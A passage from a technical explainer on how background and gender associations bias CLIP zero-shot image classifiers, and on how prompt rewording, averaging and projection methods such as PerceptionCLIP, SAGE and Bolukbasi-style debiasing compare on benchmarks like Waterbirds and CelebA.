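Its score for "landbird" is −0.10, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". The table applies the same example to the other three groups, with the same bird and background strengths.

| Picture | From the bird | From the background | Score for "waterbird" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.46 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | −0.18 | +0.28 | +0.10 | waterbird |
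| Waterbird on land | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.10 | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.46 | waterbird |

In the two common groups, the background makes the right answer more secure. In the two rare groups it reverses the answer.

The background contributes 0.4 (from the prompt) times 0.7 (from the picture) to the score, so the error occurs only when both have a background component. If either number were zero, the landbird on water would score −0.18 for "waterbird" and the classifier would label it correctly. A correction can therefore be applied to the prompts or to the image embeddings.

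More generally, let the waterbird prompt have a bird component $\beta_b$ and a background component $\beta_s$, and let $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_s$ be the strengths of the bird and the background in the picture, all positive. When bird and background disagree, the classifier is wrong if

$$\beta_s\,\alpha_s>\beta_b\,\alpha_b,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_b}>\frac{\beta_b}{\beta_s}$$

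In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the classifier still gets the picture right if the background is up to 1.5 times as strong as the bird. The picture's background is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as strong.

The log-ratio formula for an ideal contrastive model gives a rough idea of how much weight a background should get. Suppose that 95% of the training pictures with "waterbird" in the caption show water, against 5% of those with "landbird", and that within each class the bird's appearance $b$ is independent of the background. For a picture with water in it, the two scores then differ by

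$$\log\frac{p(b\mid\text{waterbird})}{p(b\mid\text{landbird})}+\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

The second term is 2.94, so the model classifies a landbird on water correctly only if the bird's appearance is at least 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. A sharp close-up of a woodpecker would easily meet this threshold, but a small dark shape in the distance might not. Using the background this way is the best possible policy on pictures with the same mix as the training data. It becomes harmful when the mix changes, as in the balanced Waterbirds test split.

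### How much background is in real prompts

Chuang and colleagues looked for such components in CLIP by comparing the embeddings of class prompts with those of bias prompts. The table gives the cosine similarities.

| Class prompt | Attribute that usually goes with it | The other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | land: 0.75 | water: 0.66 |
| Waterbird | water: 0.70 | land: 0.65 |
| Dark hair | male: 0.83 | female: 0.78 |
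| Blond hair | female: 0.85 | male: 0.77 |

Each of the four class prompts is more similar to the expected attribute. The high similarity values mean little on their own, because any two CLIP text embeddings tend to be similar. Whatever the two class prompts share adds the same amount to both scores, so the predicted class depends on how the prompts differ. For the birds, part of this difference may come from the wording, since "landbird" contains "land" and "waterbird" contains "water". Both compounds are unusual in captions, so the text encoder may have to derive their meaning from their parts. The hair prompts don't have this overlap in wording.

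Chuang and colleagues also report how plain zero-shot classifiers do on the two standard tests.

| Backbone | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 82.3% |

On Waterbirds, both classifiers are right less than half the time in their worst group. The lean in the prompts is about equally large in the two tests, since the differences within each pair of rows add up to 0.14 for birds and 0.13 for hair. Yet the ViT-L/14 classifier has a gap of 39 points on Waterbirds and only 15 on CelebA. Similarities between prompts therefore can't predict how badly a classifier will fail. The inequality above also depends on the picture and on how strongly the prompts represent the class itself, and hair colour is probably easier to recognise than a category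 as broad as "landbirds".

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of an OpenAI CLIP model in each of the four bird groups:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy on the worst group is 70.1% here, far above Chuang and colleagues' 45.3%. Published baselines for this test vary a lot, so the differences between groups are more informative than the absolute accuracies. The wrong background lowers accuracy by 18 points for waterbirds but only 9 for landbirds, whereas in the two-coordinate example it would lower both equally. This classifier also seems to be biased towards "landbird" whatever the background.

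### Better at backgrounds than at birds

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) ruled out poor recognition of both waterbirds and water as the reason a classifier confuses them. They did this by prompting CLIP for the spurious attribute instead of the class.

| What the prompts ask for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
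|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class | 59.4% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| The spurious attribute | 90.6% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |

CLIP recognises the background well in all four groups, including those where it misclassifies many birds. With larger encoders, the gap for the spurious attribute narrowed, while the gap for the class stayed the same or widened. For CelebA, the paper calls gender the class and hair colour the spurious attribute, but this is probably a mistake, as the numbers better fit the usual arrangement, in which the two are swapped.

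Setlur and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of contrastive training that has four captions, two for the class and two for the attribute. If nearly every picture captioned "waterbird" could also be captioned "water", the two captions go with almost the same pictures, so training gives them almost the same embedding. The image encoder also puts more weight on whichever feature is less noisy, often the background. The waterbird prompt then works like a second prompt for water. In this model, even with unlimited training data, class predictions are worse than chance in the worst group, while attribute predictions are accurate in every group.

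The effect is larger in the model than in the real CLIP because the model has linear encoders and, in its main version, only two embedding dimensions, which leaves little room to keep the two captions apart. In the real CLIP, the waterbird and water prompts have a similarity of 0.70, not 1, and the worst group in Setlur and colleagues' results has an accuracy of 59.4%, which is above chance. But the effect in the model has the same direction as the one they measured.

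These findings suggest that the classifier can be repaired. If a prompt about water reliably picks out pictures of water, the text encoder can supply a direction for the unwanted attribute without any labelled pictures. The image embeddings also contain enough information to classify the birds well. When Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's unchanged image embeddings, with labels for both bird and background, it reached 93.2% accuracy in the worst group. The zero-shot classifier is also linear, so the directions set by its prompts must cause much of its error. However, a prompt-based method may not find the better classifier without those labels.

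### Does this happen in natural photographs?

Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test called CounterAnimal from natural photographs on iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs. For each kind of animal, they put photographs with the background where the model was most accurate in an "easy" group and those with the background where it was least accurate in a "hard" group. They kept only animals whose accuracy differed by more than five points between the two backgrounds, which left 45 kinds and about 13,000 photographs.

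The classifier chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The selection model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. The table compares this model with other CLIP models and with two ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
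| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models depend more on these backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers do. The raw drops in accuracy are weak evidence for this, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 loses about as much as the ImageNet ResNet-50. Comparing models that do equally well on the easy photographs is fairer. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both get about 85% of those right, but the CLIP model scores 4.7 points lower on the hard ones. The difference is real but modest, and the ImageNet model has the advantage of training on exactly these classes. Choosing the photographs by CLIP's mistakes also biases the comparison against CLIP.

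In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour about 80% of the time. On test pictures with other background colours, contrastive fine-tuning was no more robust than ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour, so the contrastive loss doesn't seem to give extra protection against such associations.

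Two later papers dispute how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out each animal with a segmentation program, put it on plain grey and enlarged it. If the backgrounds caused the whole drop, the drop should have disappeared. For CLIP ViT-L/14, it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. They used the correct label to choose among the cut-outs, but an automatic choice gave nearly the same result, 8.8 points. More than half of the drop therefore remains without the original backgrounds, presumably because the hard photographs are also harder in other ways.

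*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) finds an even smaller share. Its method divides a picture into regions, blocks the image encoder's access to one region at a time and measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the most important regions lie mostly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. By this count, backgrounds explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

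The two estimates probably differ because they measure different things. A classifier may rely mainly on a spotted cat's appearance and still choose "cheetah" over "jaguar" because of the grassland behind it. In the two-coordinate example, this is a small background contribution that changes the result because the scores are close. Removing the background would reveal its effect, but the method of Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi would count the error as animal-driven, so their figure is likely to be too low. Rubinstein and colleagues' figure may be too high, because enlarging the animal also makes it easier to recognise. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP uses backgrounds in natural photographs, but the drops in the table overstate how much.

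For a more controlled test, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 24 points on average, and the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Editing artefacts may account for some of the drop. When the researchers also shrank the objects, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, as one would expect if the background determines the prediction when evidence from the object is weak.

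Newer encoders have the same problem. With the objects at their original size, the largest SigLIP 2 model in the test classified 63.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 56.5% for OpenAI's older ViT-L/14. But the background caused 25.3% of SigLIP 2's errors and only 17.1% of ViT-L/14's. Background errors therefore affected about 9% of all pictures for SigLIP 2 and 7% for ViT-L/14, so the gain in accuracy must have come from fewer errors of other kinds.

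CLIP did, however, do better than ordinary linear classifiers in *From What to How* (2025). The paper tested whether models can tell pictures of a class from distractors, which show only something associated with that class. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones, and Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops in larger models. These findings contrast with Setlur and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, so the effect of model size seems to depend on the test.

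### Does the shape of the embedding space add to the problem?

Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, although the explanation so far has treated them as spread evenly through it. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; not the 2024 paper of almost the same name) describes this separation as the "modality gap". In CLIP, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the average image embedding and the average text embedding are 0.82 apart, even though training is supposed to bring matching pairs together.

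Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone; in an untrained ResNet, pairs of pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders start with different cones, and the contrastive loss doesn't merge them. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) instead attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because its experiments removed the difference in starting points and still produced a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and captions that omit much of what the picture shows. The cause remains disputed, but the gap is still common in models of this type, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

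A short calculation shows what the gap can and can't do to a classifier. Let $u$ be an image embedding, $m$ the average of all image embeddings, and $v_w$ and $v_l$ the embeddings of the waterbird and landbird prompts. The lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" is

$$(v_w-v_l)\cdot u=(v_w-v_l)\cdot m+(v_w-v_l)\cdot(u-m)$$

Any offset that all texts share cancels in $v_w-v_l$. The offset that all images share gives the first term, which is the same for every image and so acts as a fixed preference for one class. This preference could explain why the classifier in *Perceptual Grouping* favours "landbird", but not why the same bird gets different answers on different backgrounds, since that difference comes entirely from the second term. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap can improve accuracy and fairness on some tasks, possibly because it changes these fixed preferences.

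Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that image and text embeddings form two hollow, stretched shells before they are scaled to length 1, and that neither shell is centred at the origin. Common subjects lie closer in direction to the average of their shell than rare ones do, probably because this reduces a penalty during training. When a batch contains several pictures of dogs, several captions fit each picture, but the loss treats all except one as wrong. Placing common subjects near the average makes the model less certain about them, which reduces the penalty for these false mismatches.

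Hasanebrahimi and colleagues build their correction, density-aware translation, on this idea. They argue that waterbirds on water are common and so lie near the centre, while waterbirds on land lie further out, where the waterbird prompt fits them less well. As evidence, they measured the distance from each group's average image to the waterbird prompt in CLIP ViT-L/14, relative to the spread of that group's embeddings. By this measure, landbirds on water are closer to the waterbird prompt than waterbirds on land are.

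The result illustrates the failure well but doesn't show that crowding causes it. The two-coordinate example has no crowding, yet the landbird on water still scores higher for "waterbird" (0.10) than the waterbird on land does (−0.10). A rare picture that is far from everything may also be about equally far from both class prompts, which wouldn't change the predicted class. The distances are also uncertain, because estimating the spread of a group in 768 dimensions takes more than 768 pictures, and no single split of Waterbirds has that many waterbirds on land.

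## Can rewording the prompts remove the bias?

The easiest way to reduce bias in a zero-shot classifier is to change its text prompts, which requires no training. Sometimes adding one class helps a lot. For example, adding "child" halved the share of faces aged 10 to 19 that got a crime-related or non-human label. Waterbirds isn't missing a class, but its class prompts are themselves associated with a background, so new wording has to weaken that association or make it affect both classes equally.

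### Naming every background

Group prompts are meant to make the background affect both classes equally. The user writes four prompts instead of two, one for each type of bird on each background. The classifier picks the prompt that best matches the image and outputs only its bird class. A lake should then raise the scores of both water prompts by the same amount, so that the predicted class depends on the bird.

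The table shows invented embeddings for the four prompts, in the two coordinates used earlier (bird first, then background).

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.6) |
| Landbird | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The plain class prompts misclassified the landbird on water, whose embedding was (−0.3, 0.7). With group prompts, this image scores 0.60 for "landbird on water", 0.38 for "waterbird on water" and below zero for both land prompts, so the classifier correctly labels it a landbird.

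This works only if the two water prompts have roughly equal background components. "Landbird on water" is an unusual phrase that contains both "land" and "water", and the text encoder may not combine them correctly. If the prompt's embedding were (−0.6, 0.1), its score would fall to 0.25 and the classifier would choose "waterbird on water".

Real group prompts do sometimes backfire. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies:

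| Test | Backbone | Class prompts | Group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 43.5% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 10.4% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 49.8% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 8.8% |

FMoW is a collection of satellite photographs covering 62 kinds of building or land use in five world regions, which makes 310 group prompts. On Waterbirds, average accuracy with ViT-L/14 also fell, from 83.7% to 56.1%. With the ResNet-50, average accuracy fell by 10 points even though worst-group accuracy rose by 14.

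These are probably not all new measurements. Adila and colleagues had already published identical worst-group accuracies for group prompts with both ViT models on Waterbirds and CelebA. The matching numbers should therefore count as one result. It isn't certain which wording produced them, because the two papers list different ones ("waterbird with water background" and "a photo of a waterbird in water").

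Adila and colleagues also tested two other image-text models on Waterbirds. Group prompts lowered the worst-group accuracy of AltCLIP from 35.8% to 29.4% and that of ALIGN from 50.3% to 5.8%. But group prompts helped three of four models on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which the style is the spurious attribute. ViT-L/14, for example, rose from 79.8% to 86.6%. This may be because "a sketch of a dog" is more like an ordinary caption than "a waterbird in land".

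Another cause of the failures seems to be that some group prompts score high for almost any picture. As the calculation for the modality gap showed, the average image embedding adds an amount to each prompt's score that is the same for every picture. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtracted this average before scoring the prompts. With group prompts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 66.5% for ViT-L/14, 58.9% for ViT-B/32 and 58.4% for ResNet-50. Each figure is 12 or 13 points higher than with class prompts after the same subtraction. So naming the backgrounds can help, but this version needs a set of pictures, which need not be labeled, to compute the average.

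### Inferring the background first

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, divide the decision into two steps. The classifier first estimates the context of the picture, such as its background, and then the class given that context. Let $S(y,z)$ be the score of picture $x$ for a prompt that names class $y$ in context $z$. The first step computes a probability for each context:

$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{S(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y e^{S(y,z')/\tau}}$$

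The second step computes the probability of each class within each context, and then averages over the contexts, weighted by the result of the first step:

$$p(y\mid x,z)=\frac{e^{S(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{S(y',z)}},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the classifier relies on the first step. At $\tau = 1$, the classifier uses the estimated context unchanged, and higher values bring the contexts closer to equal weight.

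We return to the landbird on water, with the faulty prompt (−0.6, 0.1), and multiply all similarities by 10 to get the scores. With $\tau$ = 1, the first step correctly gives water a probability of over 99.9%. But given water, the probability of "landbird" is only 21%, because the image is less similar to the faulty prompt than to "waterbird on water". Given land, it is 90%, but this barely affects the result because land has a probability of less than 0.1%. The classifier therefore answers "waterbird". If both contexts had equal weight, it would answer "landbird", with a probability of 56%.

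At $\tau$ = 1, the procedure is equivalent to summing $e^{S(y,z)}$ over the contexts for each class. When one score is clearly the highest, it dominates the sum, so the answer is the same as with group prompts. A higher temperature weakens this dependence on one prompt. An and colleagues usually got the best results with $\tau$ = 3 or 5, although on ImageNet the gain was only about 0.1 points.

They also describe a version whose first step uses prompts that name no class, such as "a photo of an object, on water". This should help when a group prompt scores too high in the wrong context, since CLIP recognises backgrounds well. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments.

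The table shows their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The last column adds more specific backgrounds, such as "in forest".

| Backbone | No context | Land or water | More backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Naming just land and water helped substantially on only one of the four backbones. The longer list helped on all four, perhaps because "forest" and "ocean" are closer to what captions contain.

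The exact percentages suggest that the pictures came from the training split. For instance, the 16.07% for ResNet-50 is 9 out of 56, and that split has 56 waterbirds on land. No group in the test split could give this percentage. Using the training split gives the method little advantage, since it doesn't train on the pictures. But each picture in that group changes the percentage by 1.8 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

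With ViT-L/14 on CelebA, adding gender to the prompts lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.4% to 74.3%. Average accuracy fell even more, so the gap between the two narrowed from 9.6 to 6.0 points. Adding age and race as well raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%.

Some of the benefit may come from longer prompts rather than from the right context. An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in thirteen ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them. Naming the correct alteration in the prompt raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, while adding a string of random characters raised it by 0.64 points.

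The method is also sensitive to wording, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report two results for ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds that differ only in the template for the background. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% with "A photo with a spurious feature, {label}" but 23.4% with the bare label, which is below the uncorrected classifier's 41.4%.

### Averaging the background out

The same four group prompts can also produce two new class prompts. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, treat the embedding of a group prompt as a sum of a shared part, a class vector and an attribute vector:

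$$u_{y,a}\approx u_0+u_y+u_a$$

They call the vectors $u_y$ and $u_a$ "ideal words", since they work like words but need not match the embedding of any real text. To find them, one only has to take averages. The shared part $u_0$ is the average of all the group prompts, $u_y$ is the average of the prompts for class $y$ minus $u_0$, and $u_a$ is the average of the prompts for attribute value $a$ minus $u_0$. For the invented prompts:

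| | On water | On land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Landbird | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.1) |
| Average | (0, 0.7) | (0, −0.7) | (0, 0) |

Adding the waterbird vector (0.6, 0.1) and the water vector (0, 0.7) gives (0.6, 0.8), the prompt in the top left cell. The classifier uses the two row averages and discards the attribute vectors. The landbird on water then scores −0.11 for "waterbird" and 0.11 for "landbird", so it is classified correctly. Averaging can't remove the remaining 0.1 in each row average, which is the part of the lean that remains in the class name even when the prompt specifies the background.

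Averaging is less sensitive to a single faulty prompt than taking the best match. If "landbird on water" is at (−0.6, 0.1), the landbird average becomes (−0.6, −0.35). The picture then scores −0.065 for "landbird" and −0.11 for "waterbird", so the answer is still correct.

More generally, if "landbird" scores higher than "waterbird" with every background in the prompt, it also scores higher on average, so averaging and group prompts give the same answer. They can disagree only if the higher-scoring class depends on the background in the prompt. This must happen often in practice. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 64.2% for averaging and 10.4% for group prompts. If both methods used the same prompts, they disagreed on more than half of the pictures in at least one group.

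The sum is a good approximation for many ordinary phrases. On a dataset of objects in different states, Trager and colleagues replaced 28,175 adjective-noun prompts with 360 averaged vectors, and the share of correct pairs rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell slightly, from 12.4% to 10.8%. The approximation is poor for phrases with a meaning of their own, such as "green house". An image generator drew a house that was green in colour when it received the sum instead of the phrase.

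As a correction for bias, averaging gave these results with ViT-L/14:

| Test | Worst group, plain | Worst group, averaged | Gap, plain | Gap, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.3% | 64.6% | 39.1 | 23.3 |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 83.9% | 14.9 | 1.6 |

The result on Waterbirds is between those of two versions of Chuang and colleagues' projection method (61.4% and 68.8%), and the result on CelebA is better than those of both versions. Average accuracy rose on Waterbirds and fell by about two points on CelebA.

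The CelebA result is less reliable than it looks. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to only 76.7% with ViT-L/14, and lowered it from 69.7% to 65.7% with ResNet-50. On the satellite photographs, it fell from 18.1% to 11.1%. However, averaging was less sensitive than PerceptionCLIP to the change of template, scoring 62.0% and 60.3% with the two wordings.

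### Choosing a template for each picture

Averaging removes only what varies between the prompts. The 80 standard templates for ImageNet vary in things like photo quality and artistic medium, so their average should keep most of the bias towards water or land. Tests in *SAGE* support this, as averaging the 80 templates left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds almost unchanged. (*SAGE* here is the method for choosing prompts, not the paper of the same name on generating training pictures.)

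*SAGE* instead chooses one of the 80 templates for each picture. For a template $T$, let $T(y)$ be the prompt with class $y$ filled in. The separation score is the difference between the highest and the lowest class similarity:

$$\sigma_T(x)=\max_y\cos\big(f(x),g(T(y))\big)-\min_y\cos\big(f(x),g(T(y))\big)$$

The classifier computes this score for every template and uses the highest-scoring template to choose the class. This needs no labels and no knowledge of the spurious attribute. The rationale is that a biased template raises the similarity for the wrong class, bringing it close to the similarity for the right one.

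That holds only when the correct class scores highest. Suppose one template gives the original class prompts, (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.4), and another gives the less biased prompts (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.2). For the landbird on water, the first template scores "waterbird" higher by 0.20, and the second scores "landbird" higher by 0.08. *SAGE* would choose the first template and get the wrong answer. Its score measures how far a template separates the classes, regardless of whether the bird or the background causes the separation. With more than two classes, it also compares the best class with the worst, which reveals little about the gap between the top two.

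In tests on five models, *SAGE* nevertheless had the best average results. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the models.

| Test | One fixed template | Random template | Average of 80 | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.7% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| CelebA | 75.3% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 80.6% |

RoboShot, which corrects the image embeddings, averaged 41.5% on Waterbirds and 79.5% on CelebA. *SAGE* raised the average worst-group accuracy on PACS from 75.5% to 81.9%.

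On Waterbirds, a random template provides about 40% of the gain over the fixed template, so the fixed template was a weak starting point. For ResNet-50, choosing a template at random (45.8%) and averaging all 80 templates (48.4%) both beat *SAGE* (41.3%). With ALIGN, *SAGE* did three points worse than the fixed template. No model using *SAGE* got more than 47.8% of its worst group right, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The evidence linking high separation to high worst-group accuracy comes only from CelebA, where the correlation was positive for all five models.

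### When is wording enough?

The four methods differ in what the user has to supply. The last column shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, before and after the correction.

| Method | Needed in advance | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Group prompts | The spurious attribute and all its values | 31.9% → 10.4% |
| PerceptionCLIP | The attribute, a good list of values and a temperature | 44.6% → 61.1% |
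| Ideal words | The attribute and all its values | 45.3% → 64.6% |
| *SAGE* | A list of general templates | 27.6% → 47.8% |

The starting accuracies range from 27.6% to 45.3% for nominally the same model, so ranking the methods by final accuracy would be unfair. If the attribute is known, averaging is the best method to try first. It does well with the ViT models on Waterbirds, is less sensitive to wording than PerceptionCLIP, and leaves only one vector per class, so classification takes no more compute than before. *SAGE* is the only option here for a user who doesn't know what the bias is, but its gains on Waterbirds are smaller and less reliable.

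Rewording is most likely to be enough when captions often mention the attribute and it has only a few values. This is true of gender on CelebA, where the better methods bring worst-group accuracy to somewhat over 80% with ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, even the best of these methods misclassify about a third of the worst group, whereas Setlur and colleagues' linear classifier, trained with labels on unchanged CLIP embeddings, classified 93.2% of its worst group correctly.

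In either case, the user needs labelled pictures from every group to check the result, because the same rewording can help one backbone and harm another. A few dozen per group would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 31.9% to 10.4%.

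## How does projection remove a bias from a prompt's embedding?

Projection takes a direction along which the unwanted attribute varies and removes the prompt embedding's component in that direction. This edits the embedding directly and leaves the text encoder unchanged, whereas rewording the prompt changes the embedding only through the encoder. The technique comes from research on word vectors and is older than CLIP.

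### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

In word2vec, each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. The difference between two such vectors often reflects how the words differ in meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as from "king" to "queen", so a program can complete analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

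A single pair gives only a noisy estimate of the gender direction, partly because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two words of pair $i$, the gender direction $g$ is the vector of length 1 that overlaps most with all ten differences:

$$g=\arg\max_{\|g\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i\cdot g)^2$$

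This is the leading eigenvector of the matrix $\sum_i d_i d_i^T$, where the outer product $d\,d^T$ is the matrix that turns a vector $v$ into $(d\cdot v)\,d$. The correction for CLIP below uses the same matrix. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. The positions of occupation words along the she/he direction had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical the occupations are.

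The correction has two steps. "Neutralise" deletes the gender component of every word that should have none, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

"Equalise" deals with pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender but in nothing else. Let $\mu$ be the average of the two vectors and $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ the part of the average that has nothing to do with gender. The new vectors are

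$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

An invented example shows why neutralising alone may not be enough. The three coordinates stand for gender, childcare and everything else, with "grandmother" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "babysit" at (0.28, 0.96, 0).

| | "babysit" and "grandmother" | "babysit" and "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| Original similarity | 0.94 | 0.58 |
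| After neutralising "babysit" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After also equalising the pair | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1, 0), but it is still closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because "grandmother" has a larger childcare component. Equalising gives both words the same childcare component, 0.7.

Projection requires deciding which words may keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words by dictionary definition, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases, and treated the rest as neutral. A majority of crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she/he analogies to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% afterwards. In the analogies, the counterpart of "doctor" went from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by less than half a point. A softer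 variant, which balances removing gender against preserving all similarities between words, removed fewer stereotypes. Later critics objected that projection hides part of the bias instead of removing it.

### Deleting everything the bias prompts describe

The weights of a zero-shot classifier are text embeddings, so the same operation can apply to them. Chuang and colleagues used bias prompts to find the directions to delete. They wrote eight prompts for Waterbirds, which name a land background, a forest, a mountain, a wood, a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port. They wrote six for CelebA, such as "A photo of a man." and "A photo of a female celebrity."

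Put the embeddings of the $m$ bias prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. Any mixture of them has the form $Ac$, where $c$ is a list of $m$ weights. To find the part of a class prompt $z$ that such a mixture can reproduce, choose the weights that minimise $\|z-Ac\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$A^TA\,c=A^Tz,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=(A^TA)^{-1}A^Tz$$

Subtracting this best mixture from $z$ leaves

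$$z-Ac=P_0z,\qquad P_0=I-A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$$

Multiplying out gives $P_0A=0$, so the corrected class prompt is at right angles to every bias prompt. With a single bias prompt $a$ of length 1, the formula reduces to $z-(a\cdot z)\,a$, which is the neutralising step without the rescaling.

The factor $(A^TA)^{-1}$ is necessary because bias prompts overlap. Suppose two of them have a similarity of 0.8 and the vector to correct equals the first, $a_1$. Subtracting the two components separately would give $a_1-a_1-0.8\,a_2=-0.8\,a_2$, which points in the opposite direction from the second prompt's embedding, whereas the full formula gives zero.

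Projection requires only the bias prompts, with no images or labels. It is computed once, before any images are classified, so it doesn't slow classification.

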